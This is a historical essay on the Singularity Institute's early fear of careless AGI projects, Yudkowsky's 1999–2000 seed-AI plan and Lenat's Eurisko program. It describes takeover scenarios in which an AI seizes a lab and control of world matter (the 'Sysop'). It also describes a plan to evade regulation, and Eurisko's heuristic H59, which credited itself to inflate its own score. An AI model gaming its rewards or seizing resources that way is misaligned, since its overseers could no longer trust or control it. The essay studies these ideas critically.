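# The Singularity Institute and the race against careless AGI projects before 2012

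## The Singularity Institute and its fear of careless AGI projects

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit founded to build a machine smarter than people and safe for them. Over its first decade, its staff came to fear that somebody else would build an unsafe one first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. Brandon Reinhart (2011), an outsider who examined its tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination*, found that it ended 2004 with about $32,000 and that its grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky. Larger donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, began contributing in 2006, and revenue reached $914,898 in 2010, according to ProPublica's summary of the filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The mission on the tax forms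 changed twice, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* transcribes each version. From 2000 to 2006 it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it became "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", with a second clause about fostering a research community. The 2010 version put "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" first and added a general aim of helping humanity survive future technology.

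The Institute's public statements closely match the first wording. In 2001 Yudkowsky announced its tax-exempt status in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He gave the long-term purpose as designing and teaching the program that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The website still described a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" in April 2004, when a blogger quoted it in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). The later forms match the public statements less closely. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) describes research, education and outreach, and does not mention building a machine. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society",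 without specifying who would create it. The organisation, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, uses nearly the same sentence in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025). The stated aim moved from making an AI towards ensuring that whoever makes one does so safely, although the forms kept the word "develop" until 2012.

### The terms

The "Singularity" in the Institute's name is the moment when technology produces a greater-than-human intelligence, as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines it. This nearly book-length document, which the Institute published in June 2001, established much of the Institute's vocabulary.

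Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to learn and reason across most domains, as humans do. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves, could only play chess, while an AGI could learn chess, then contract law, then chip design. An AGI project is a company, laboratory or lone programmer openly trying to build such a system. A careless project is one that goes ahead without a worked-out design for safe goals, even if its builders mean well.

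A seed AI is a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter. If it halves the time its own searches take, for example, it can use the time saved to find the next improvement sooner. Yudkowsky counted Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the first attempt at a seed AI. Eurisko's rules of thumb could rewrite one another, so that "investigate extreme cases" became "investigate cases close to extremes", but he noted that the program had no general intelligence.

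Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. To show what an AI without such goals might do, he told a story he recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. A Friendly AI would understand that nobody wants a proof if getting it means killing everyone.

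A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too fast for people to correct. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary gives the time as "days or hours". For example, a system might program about as well as its makers on Monday and better than any of them by Thursday. A soft takeoff is gradual. The same system might take fifteen years to improve that much, while competitors copy it, users report its faults and its owners repair them. The glossary has no entry for soft takeoff, which suggests that the Institute was paying more attention to hard takeoff.

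### The argument

The fear of careless projects comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A small team can build an AGI.
2. The first AGI may improve itself very fast.
3. Most goals that its builders could give it are bad for people.
4. Most builders are not working on goals.
5. So the first success may be the last, because nobody gets a second try.

Yudkowsky based his case for the small team on a trend in computing. He conceded that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would take. But a single chip performed around a billion operations per second in March 2001, that figure doubled every couple of years, and more computing power makes up for less insight. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line sinking slowly from far above human ability towards a row of peaks, which represented the best AI projects of the day. AI would arrive when the line touched the highest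 peak. With vast computing power, he wrote, "any good hacker may be able to do it", and with still more, somebody might do it by accident.

This reasoning indicates a direction but not a date. It also leaves the size of the team open, since the leading project could as easily be a rich laboratory as a few programmers in a rented office, and Yudkowsky allowed that differences in funding might matter more than differences in talent. The evidence on this premise comes from the successive projects of the AGI developer Ben Goertzel (Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog), the other small AGI companies of the 2000s, and DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010.

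Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff on the grounds that a program can rewrite itself and add hardware, and that transistors run far faster than neurons. These are good reasons to expect that AI could pass the human level, but they don't determine how quickly. That depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the program gets better at finding them. If the first round of redesign takes a year, each round doubles the program's speed, and every round is equally hard, later rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth, and so on, and any number of them fit inside two years. If each round is instead twice as hard as the one before, every round takes a year, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. Nobody in 2001 had data to choose between the two cases. The nearest thing to a test is Eurisko, a real program that modified its own rules.

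The main support for the premise about bad goals is the Riemann story, in which an AI with a harmless goal kills people because pursuing that goal leads it to seek resources. A great many other goals would lead to the same behaviour, so a builder who simply leaves human welfare out has probably made something dangerous. The story is a thought experiment, but it is hard to dismiss. In 2001 Yudkowsky was calmer about the danger than the Institute's later reputation would suggest. He thought that people brought up the AI that obeys the letter of an order and misses its spirit "far too often given its relative severity and probability". He also expected that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. Timelines says he realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality,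 so the founders seem to have started the Institute before its main theorist fully held this premise. Goertzel, who was the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, rejected the argument in an October 2010 essay titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The other main evidence is the Institute's attempt to work out a design for safe goals, and critics' responses to it.

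The early documents are more hopeful than the premise that other builders were ignoring goals. Yudkowsky expected, and said he hoped, that the projects nearest a hard takeoff would be the ones deliberately trying for it, and that their builders would tend to take Friendliness seriously. He reasoned that with the computing power of 2001, only a genius could build an AI, and a genius could probably handle the problem of goals as well. The danger from rivals would grow with time, because cheaper computing would lower the intelligence needed to build an AI but not the intelligence needed to make it Friendly, until somebody could build one without being able to make it Friendly.

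That hope is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the fourth premise, and the way to judge between them is to look at the Institute's dealings with other developers. Goertzel was again an early case. As chief technology officer of Webmind, he called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years, but it did not ultimately persuade him that a careless project would probably end in disaster. DeepMind, which came out of the same circle, is a later case. By August 2011 the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. If true, this shows how few people worked on the problem full time, but not that AGI developers gave it no thought.

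Yudkowsky argued for the conclusion by comparing new superhuman AIs to cards turned over from a deck. Each AI founds a territory of its own. Most are good and a few are bad but keep to themselves, but eventually one is an aggressor that takes everything not already behind impregnable defences, just as the ace of spades eventually comes up. The number of projects therefore matters a great deal. He guessed that if computing power became so plentiful that a builder could gain speed by skipping Friendliness, humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred". He gave no calculation, but if each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of going fatally wrong, ten would all go right about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time.

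On this view, a single good AI ends the danger only if it also prevents later projects from producing a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would probably do so by becoming what he called a Sysop, an operating system for all the matter in the solar system that keeps its inhabitants from harming one another. Whether the first AI is good or bad, the argument assumes that it gets far enough ahead of the rest of the world to decide matters alone. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in late 2008, doubted that any single project would get that far ahead.

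### Three responses

People who took this argument seriously could respond in three ways. They could build a Friendly AI first, so that the first success would be safe. They could persuade other builders to adopt safe designs, so that it would matter less who succeeded first. Or they could try to slow dangerous work, by regulation or other means, until someone had solved the problem of goals. How much each response was worth depended on how close the other projects were to succeeding, which can't be inferred from the argument itself.

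With $32,000 in the bank, the Institute had no realistic chance of building AGI before a rival that was one year from success. If its rivals were thirty years away, it had no reason to hurry, and hurrying could have made it a careless project itself. Racing made sense only between these extremes, and only for a group that was actually building something. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff in February 2011, they spoke of laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI team "in the future".

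A project's lead over its nearest rival also limited how careful it could be. Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a controlled ascent, in which the AI counts its own improvements. After 50,000 improvements that no programmer has watched, it stops seeking further growth and calls for help. If growth continues past 51,000, it goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. Each pause gives competitors time to catch up, so he wanted the ascent to be fast, and it had to be faster if the project's lead was shorter.

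Persuading other projects looked easier by comparison. If Friendliness took only a tenth of the effort, a project could add it without losing the race. But persuasion protects people directly only if the project can build an AGI and its builders still have time to change their design. Persuading a team with no prospect of success may still help to spread the idea. Yudkowsky thought this spread mattered most when many projects were tied for the lead, because awareness then had to reach the whole field.

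Slowing work down is most useful when success is near, because little time remains for research on goals. If success is far off, restrictions do their harm early for a benefit that may never come. Yudkowsky opposed restrictions in either case. He argued that computing power would keep growing during the delay and make a careless AI easier to build, and that a ban would leave the lead to a "fringe group, rogue state" or others who cared less about safety. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the neglect of the political process a fundamental error. Their disagreement was partly about time, because a political process needs years to produce anything and a project on the verge of a hard takeoff would not leave that much time.

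The Institute never had a good estimate of how far away AGI was. Yudkowsky had set early target dates in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published in January 2000, before the Institute existed. In 2009 the staff launched The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build their own technology forecasts. The Institute's August 2011 plan still listed "Estimate prospects for AGI development" as a task.

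## The Plan to Singularity: a race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky first set a deadline for building an AI because he hoped to finish before anyone developed molecular nanotechnology, not because of rival AI projects. Molecular nanotechnology would use microscopic machines to build things atom by atom, including more of the same machines. He expected armies to turn it into weapons that could wipe out humanity. A superhuman AI could prevent this. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), announced on 1 January 2000, explains how he meant to build one by 2010, provided that work began soon.

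Yudkowsky (1999) had argued for haste a year earlier, when he was 19, in *Re: Major Technologies*. He wrote that nuclear deterrence would fail with nanotechnology because a country could develop the weapons with less warning, gain more by striking first and get more benefit from using them. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before their rivals were ready. He also thought that researchers would naively publish their methods, and that somebody would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. He called the defences that people at the Foresight Institute hoped for "a pipe dream". Although he was young, he would not ask for more time, because Zyvex, a company working on nanotechnology, "won't wait".

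These are reasons to think nanotechnology is dangerous, but they don't show when the danger would arrive. Yudkowsky admitted in *The Plan to Singularity* that he found it hard to picture how events would lead to war. He could find no account of the stages the technology would go through, what people could do with it at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He therefore set his deadline without the information it most depended on, since those details decide whether defences can keep up with weapons.

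### Why almost any AI would do

The stated goal of *The Plan to Singularity* was "the existence of at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". Failure meant any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Under a literal reading, an AI that killed every human would still meet the goal, since the AI itself would be an intelligent survivor. Yudkowsky did not want that. He counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, and he wanted later versions of his AI to have safe goals. But he also wrote in the plan that people could not afford to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

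The odds behind this view come from a message that he sent in March 1999 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted it in a reply on 25 March. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", without dividing the other 70 per cent among causes. He gave these dates:

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic | Most realistic |
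|---|---|---|
| War fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Seed AI becomes superhuman | 2006 | 2020 |
| First human becomes superhuman | 2025 | 2040 |

On the realistic dates, the war came first.

His argument for building an AI anyway can be put in terms of two probabilities, the chance *b* that people do well if a superhuman AI arrives and the chance *s* that they do well if none does. Haste makes an AI more likely to arrive, so it helps whenever *b* is greater than *s*, even if the project will probably fail. Yudkowsky put *b* at about one half. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him calling our treatment by superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip" that offered ten times as much hope as all the other happy outcomes together, so he thought *s* was tiny. If *s* is 2 per cent, even an AI with only a 5 per cent chance of being benevolent is the better choice.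 Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, could therefore recommend creating an AI as fast as possible "almost regardless" of whether it was likely to be hostile.

Both of Yudkowsky's correspondents thought he had set *s* too low. Den Otter called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and considered a superintelligence far more dangerous. He trusted no superintelligence unless it was himself, so he wanted to settle Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become one. Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony was impractical, and that if only one person could win this way, everybody would sabotage everybody else. Billy Brown believed that humans had a very good chance of coping with new technology without an early AI. He still favoured speed, because he could not see why a superintelligence would want to harm people, and because faster progress would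 save people who would otherwise die of old age.

The quarrel continued in July, when den Otter described the AI route as "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity. Each man's accusation follows from his estimates of *b* and *s*, for which neither had much evidence.

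### How he set the deadline

In June 1999, as he began writing the plan, Yudkowsky (1999) remarked in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* that a futurist sees possibilities while a Singularitarian sees goals. His target dates were goals in this sense. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably 2005, because he thought more destructive technologies would probably arrive if he took longer. He said explicitly that 2010 was not the most likely date.

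To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others arrived first. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article in which Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, predicted it for 2015. He adjusted this for later developments and other experts' guesses, and arrived at an even chance of nanotechnology by 2012. He then moved the date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

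The plan therefore had to bring AI forward by ten years. Yudkowsky thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, whereas uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up. Intelligence augmentation, which meant raising human intelligence by biological or technical means, was also too slow. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in a message of 5 April in the same thread that it mostly had to begin in infancy, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he did not expect children modified in this way to contribute before 2030.

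By Yudkowsky's own estimates, 2010 was a poor deadline. If nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, and war followed quickly, a project finished in 2010 would be too late about half the time. He seems to have recognized this, since elsewhere in the plan he moved the deadline closer to 2005 and called the prospect of meeting it "damned tenuous".

### From open source to a rented supercomputer

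In January 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. *The Plan to Singularity* therefore spreads the work among volunteers and companies, in four steps.

The first step was an open-source AI architecture called Aicore, which anyone could use and improve, as programmers had done with Linux. Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction, and outside programmers would add modules for particular subjects. A module for a company's cash flow, for example, would represent the accounts and detect simple facts about them. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in the accounts too. Yudkowsky took Eurisko as his example and hoped to match or exceed its performance. A companion project, Flare, would produce a programming language that an AI could easily read and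 annotate.

The next step was an AI industry. Yudkowsky wanted its first products to be mundane tools that helped programmers write and debug software. He said that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have a strong financial reason to adopt the tools and pay for better ones. The same work would also be progress toward a seed AI, because a program that understands other programs is closer to understanding itself. Eventually Aicore would be able to translate any program, including itself, into Flare and then back into fast machine code.

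A central team would then turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI called Elisson. The programmers would explain every part of its design to it, along with the reasons for each, and give it the goal of thinking better. When Elisson showed signs that it could reach superintelligence, they would spend a couple of million dollars to quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days.

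Three months earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a more public ending. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a timeline from October 1999, described a seed AI running on spare computers around the world on 8 January 2008. It would begin rewriting itself at nine in the morning, take over the Institute's nanotechnology lab at ten, and bring about the Singularity by two in the afternoon. He dropped the worldwide network from the plan partly because such a visible project would attract regulation, which he intended to oppose or evade.

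The nanotechnology lab stayed in the plan, and the AI would win the race by getting the dangerous technology first. Yudkowsky wanted a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser in the basement, and guessed that a superintelligence could use them to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days. Its machines would then spread around the world, disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. In August 1999, he had suggested in *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that the AI could instead use the internet to operate a poorly secured lab at Zyvex, the company he was racing.

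If people developed nanotechnology before AI, he wanted survival stations in space and a crude seed AI, designed in advance, that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He considered the seed AI the most effective measure because it would shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanotechnology and the first superintelligence.

Yudkowsky estimated that the project would take four years to win a substantial number of users and six more to do everything else, but he called all his development times "wild guesses". He thought that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would keep it alive for three years. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote to the same list on 29 March that his movement had less money than time or brains. When he published the plan, Flare had no finished design, and he described the first version of Aicore as "simply an idea".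 The early steps were specific enough to attempt, but for the later ones he listed the abilities that the software would need and gave little explanation of how anyone would create them.

### A private team

The open-source plan lasted about a year at most. After the Institute's founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* declaring much of it obsolete. The Institute no longer planned to use open source, and it might not need an AI industry. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. The old plan would be the fallback if seed AI proved harder than expected.

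This reversed the belief that had justified the open-source plan, that no single project could afford to build a mind. The note mentions no working program or experiment, so the evidence for the change seems to have been his own theoretical progress. It also doesn't mention the danger of giving careless people the code, which would have been a good reason for secrecy. But if one small private team could build a seed AI, others could too, and the Institute would have to consider what their AIs might do.

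### The change of rival

Yudkowsky worried little about other AI projects in 1999, partly because of his beliefs about morality. In another message of 25 March, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that with enough superintelligence he and a fellow list member would arrive at the same truth, whatever ideas they started with. If the same holds for AIs, the goals a builder chooses matter little in the long run, and another team's success would be almost as good as Yudkowsky's own. The main danger would be that an early version runs amok before it becomes wise.

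Yudkowsky's later accounts make him sound surer than he was in March 1999, when he put the odds that superintelligences would be benevolent at fifty-fifty. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message to SL4, the mailing list where the Institute's staff argued with AGI developers, Yudkowsky (2004) described himself as having been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Either he grew more confident after March 1999, or he later forgot how much he had doubted.

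The sources also differ slightly on when Yudkowsky changed his mind. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and recognised what was wrong with them. The Timelines chronology places his change of mind about morality somewhere between 2000 and 2003. In April 2001, his note on the obsolete parts of the plan still did not list the race against nanotechnology. Two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was already treating good goals as something programmers had to design, though he was fairly relaxed about the risk of failure. He seems to have accepted the need for safe goals by 2001 and become alarmed about it in 2002.

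By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky also saw Moore's Law, the trend towards ever cheaper computing power, as a reason to hurry. In 2000 he had wanted to protect the trend because his own AI would need the hardware, but cheap hardware would help everyone else as well. A reader's comment under his essay quotes a statement he made on 9 December 2002, and asks whether he made it before or after his realisation. In it he said that he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence with anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on them, but that nobody was paying enough attention to do that, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

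*b* was a single number in the earlier argument, but it now depended on how an AI's builders had handled the problem of goals. It might be high if they had solved the problem and close to zero if they had ignored it. A careless project therefore no longer offered a second chance of rescue from nanotechnology, and might be worse than having no AI at all.

Yudkowsky also came to distrust the kind of reasoning that had led him to accept a coin flip. In the 2008 essay, he wrote that an action could still get you killed even if you could show it was the best one available. He told readers in the comments that you can't see the problem clearly until you can "turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock".

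### The forecast in hindsight

The missed target of 2010 is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, since he never called it the likely date. But he did forecast a nanotechnological war before 2015, and he was wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, notes that nobody developed transformative molecular nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015. Zyvex therefore did not produce the breakthrough he had thought was imminent. The realistic date for a superhuman seed AI, 2020, also passed without one.

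Critics have not always reported the forecast accurately. The same website says he gave nanotechnology a more than 70 per cent chance of arriving in those years, but the message that den Otter quoted gives humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article in Truthdig, says he predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, but in the plan he gave the technology an even chance of existing by then.

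Molecular manufacturing still looks distant. In *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called the problem extremely hard and did not expect humans to solve it soon. Another agreed and suspected that Yudkowsky now would too. These are informal opinions, but the participants took the technology seriously enough to discuss whether a superintelligence could develop it.

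Yudkowsky based his dates for nanotechnology on experts' guesses and news of recent progress, and he had found no explanation of the steps needed to build a machine that can copy itself. His mistake is easy to understand, because he had seen IBM spell its name in xenon atoms and researchers form chemical bonds mechanically, both of which sceptics might once have doubted. But moving a few atoms shows only that the first step is possible, and building a machine that can copy itself takes a great many more steps.

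The mistake also weakened the argument for haste, which depended on *s* being tiny. A single outcome cannot prove that a probability was wrong, because people sometimes survive great dangers by luck. But the weapons were never built, so humanity did not need much luck. If Yudkowsky's team had switched on a seed AI on 8 January 2008, it would have taken what he had called a fifty-fifty risk in order to avoid a war that was not going to happen.

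## Eurisko: could one program take off by accident?

Yudkowsky's one real example of software that could redesign itself was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976 and developed over the next six years. *The Plan to Singularity* called it the best existing example of a seed AI "or, for that matter, of any AI", and Yudkowsky thought a thousand programmers would be playing with the source code if they could get it. By 2001 he also thought Lenat had run a small risk of ending the world by switching it on. If he was right, even one researcher could carelessly endanger the world without intending to build a superhuman AI.

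### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program, which looked for new concepts in mathematics. AM relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next. It could not discover new heuristics, so it had no good rules for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat decided to treat heuristics as one more subject for a program to explore.

Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that he stored each heuristic as a record made up of named slots, the same format he used for any other concept, such as a number or a type of weapon. Some slots held short code that tested whether the rule applied, and others held the actions to take if it did. Further slots recorded who or what had created the rule and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. Because of this shared format, a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic.

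The program worked through lists of tasks in order of priority. For each task, it looked up the heuristics attached to the relevant concept, ran the ones that applied and noted the results. It raised or lowered a concept's worth based on those results. For example, after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between the game's "energy gun" and other weapons and found very little, it lowered the energy gun's worth from 500 to 400.

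Lenat describes how Eurisko rewrote a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a history. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, which required several conditions to hold together. Eurisko replaced the "and" in this test with "or", so that any one condition was enough. The new version, H12′, passed the quick test much more often but passed the full test no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another was never to generalise the quick test. Most such lessons were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and tracked the results. It eventually made the rule about "and" and "or" permanent,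 along with a variant of the other.

This was real self-modification. The program changed one of its own rules, detected that the change was bad and learned to avoid similar changes. But avoiding one kind of useless edit is much simpler than redesigning a mind.

### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships. The rules fill about 200 pages. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and tried to work out which differences explained the result. It turned the likely explanations into new design rules, which guided later alterations.

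The winning fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, just under the legal limit of 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Lenat also included a small, agile ship based on a discovery made by accident in the simulations, where the enemy could never hit a similar lifeboat in an otherwise terrible fleet. In the final, he pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly he could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and start again as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

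Lenat had never played the game before the tournament. When the organisers changed the rules for 1982, he won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour.

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. The program ran for about 1,300 hours. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He said Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules but discovered very little about real naval design. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm.

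The tournaments are good evidence that a program could find things people had missed in a large, little-explored set of rules. They are much weaker evidence that it could improve without help, since a person was removing its bad ideas every day.

### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he could not see what was so good about it. He then found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for the work of other heuristics.

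This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

H59 supports Yudkowsky's premise about goals better than his premise about speed. The program was supposed to reward useful rules, but it actually rewarded a high score, which a rule could get without being useful. Nobody intended this, and it didn't require great intelligence. But a program that puts its effort into inflating its own scores isn't getting better at discovery, so the same flaw could stop self-improvement long before it became dangerous.

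### What Yudkowsky claimed

In April 2001, Wired reported Yudkowsky's view that when "one researcher" started a program, there was a 5 per cent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. The sentence doesn't name the researcher or the program, but they are almost certainly Lenat and Eurisko, because Yudkowsky expressed the same idea in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he circulated in several drafts before publishing it that June. He wrote there that Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first switched on Eurisko.

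That passage does not give a percentage, and "tiny" would be a strange word for one chance in twenty. Yudkowsky went on to compare the risk with the Manhattan Project physicists' worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which they had allegedly given a three-in-a-million chance. Five per cent is nearly 17,000 times as large. He may have given the higher figure in conversation or in other writing, or Wired may have misunderstood him. It is safer to attribute to him the claim that the risk was real than the five per cent figure.

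Wired's wording also obscures that he was judging an old event. Yudkowsky was a small child when Lenat was developing Eurisko, and his claim was about what a careful person should have believed then. When members of an online forum checked the sentence in 2014, one concluded that it was not literally false, but "I wouldn't call it truthful", because it left out that nobody had ever run a program of this kind and that people knew less at the time. The complaint is fair, because a reader of Wired could easily have supposed that Yudkowsky expected the world to end whenever somebody tested new software.

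He argued that a hard takeoff was at least possible in theory, because nobody in the early 1980s knew that the methods of classical AI were a dead end or that the computers of the day were far too weak for human-level intelligence. If one had begun, nothing in Eurisko's design would have made the result friendly to people. He was most disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the danger, whereas the physicists had taken their three-in-a-million chance seriously enough to write a paper on it.

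The comparison makes a good case for thinking about the risk beforehand, but it is much less useful for estimating that risk. The physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate whether a fire in the atmosphere could sustain itself. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a threshold similar to the critical mass of a bomb, but he had no theory from which to calculate where it was or how far below it Eurisko had been. Eurisko was harder to predict because it was the first of its kind, but most new kinds of program do nothing dramatic, and ignorance alone gives no basis for deciding whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

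### Was 5 per cent too high?

The forum members also disagreed about what probability of a takeoff would have been reasonable. One thought that even 5 per cent would have been much too paranoid, since Eurisko and its successors had fallen so far short. Another compared the estimate to that of a person who understands how an atomic bomb works but not how much uranium it needs. That person might reasonably give a 50 per cent chance that two fist-sized lumps will explode when pushed together, and the estimate would still be reasonable given what they knew, even if the bomb turned out to need ten times as much. A third member pointed out that the isotope in the example, uranium-238, would not produce such an explosion in any quantity. This somewhat weakens the analogy, because a person who knew a little more would have put the chance at zero.

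The fact that Eurisko did not take off is weak evidence about how likely a takeoff was. Someone who put the chance at 5 per cent would still expect no takeoff 95 per cent of the time. If you start out equally inclined to believe this person and another who says the chance was practically zero, one uneventful run should lower your confidence in the first only from 50 per cent to about 49. How the program fell short is more informative.

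In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) trace AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat had explained this difficulty at length in his earlier article. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Small changes to the code often produced another sensible concept, because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a smaller share of the changes produced anything useful.

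Heuristics were worse still, because many contained more than a page of code. When Lenat first let them modify one another, the results were terrible "time after time". He and his colleagues gradually divided the code among many specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and small changes made sense again. Eurisko then began to produce valuable heuristics, but it needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found. It could invent some slots itself, though people had designed most of the format that made this possible.

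Lenat gave Eurisko about fifty heuristics for mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. A takeoff would require new heuristics to speed up the discovery of further ones, and Lenat did not report that these did.

Eurisko was also poor at the kind of self-improvement that matters most for a seed AI. It learned to replace one Lisp test for equality with a faster one and tried this throughout its own code. A few of the replacements were improvements, but most introduced bugs. Lenat had hoped the program would usefully rewrite the code that controlled its operation, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs".

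Much of this was known before Eurisko did anything impressive. Lenat had already seen AM run down, and his early attempts to let heuristics modify one another had failed. By the time Eurisko worked well, he had watched it improve slowly for years, largely through his own efforts, so he never switched on a finished and wholly untested program. Even without hindsight, a careful observer in his position could have put the chance of a takeoff far below 5 per cent.

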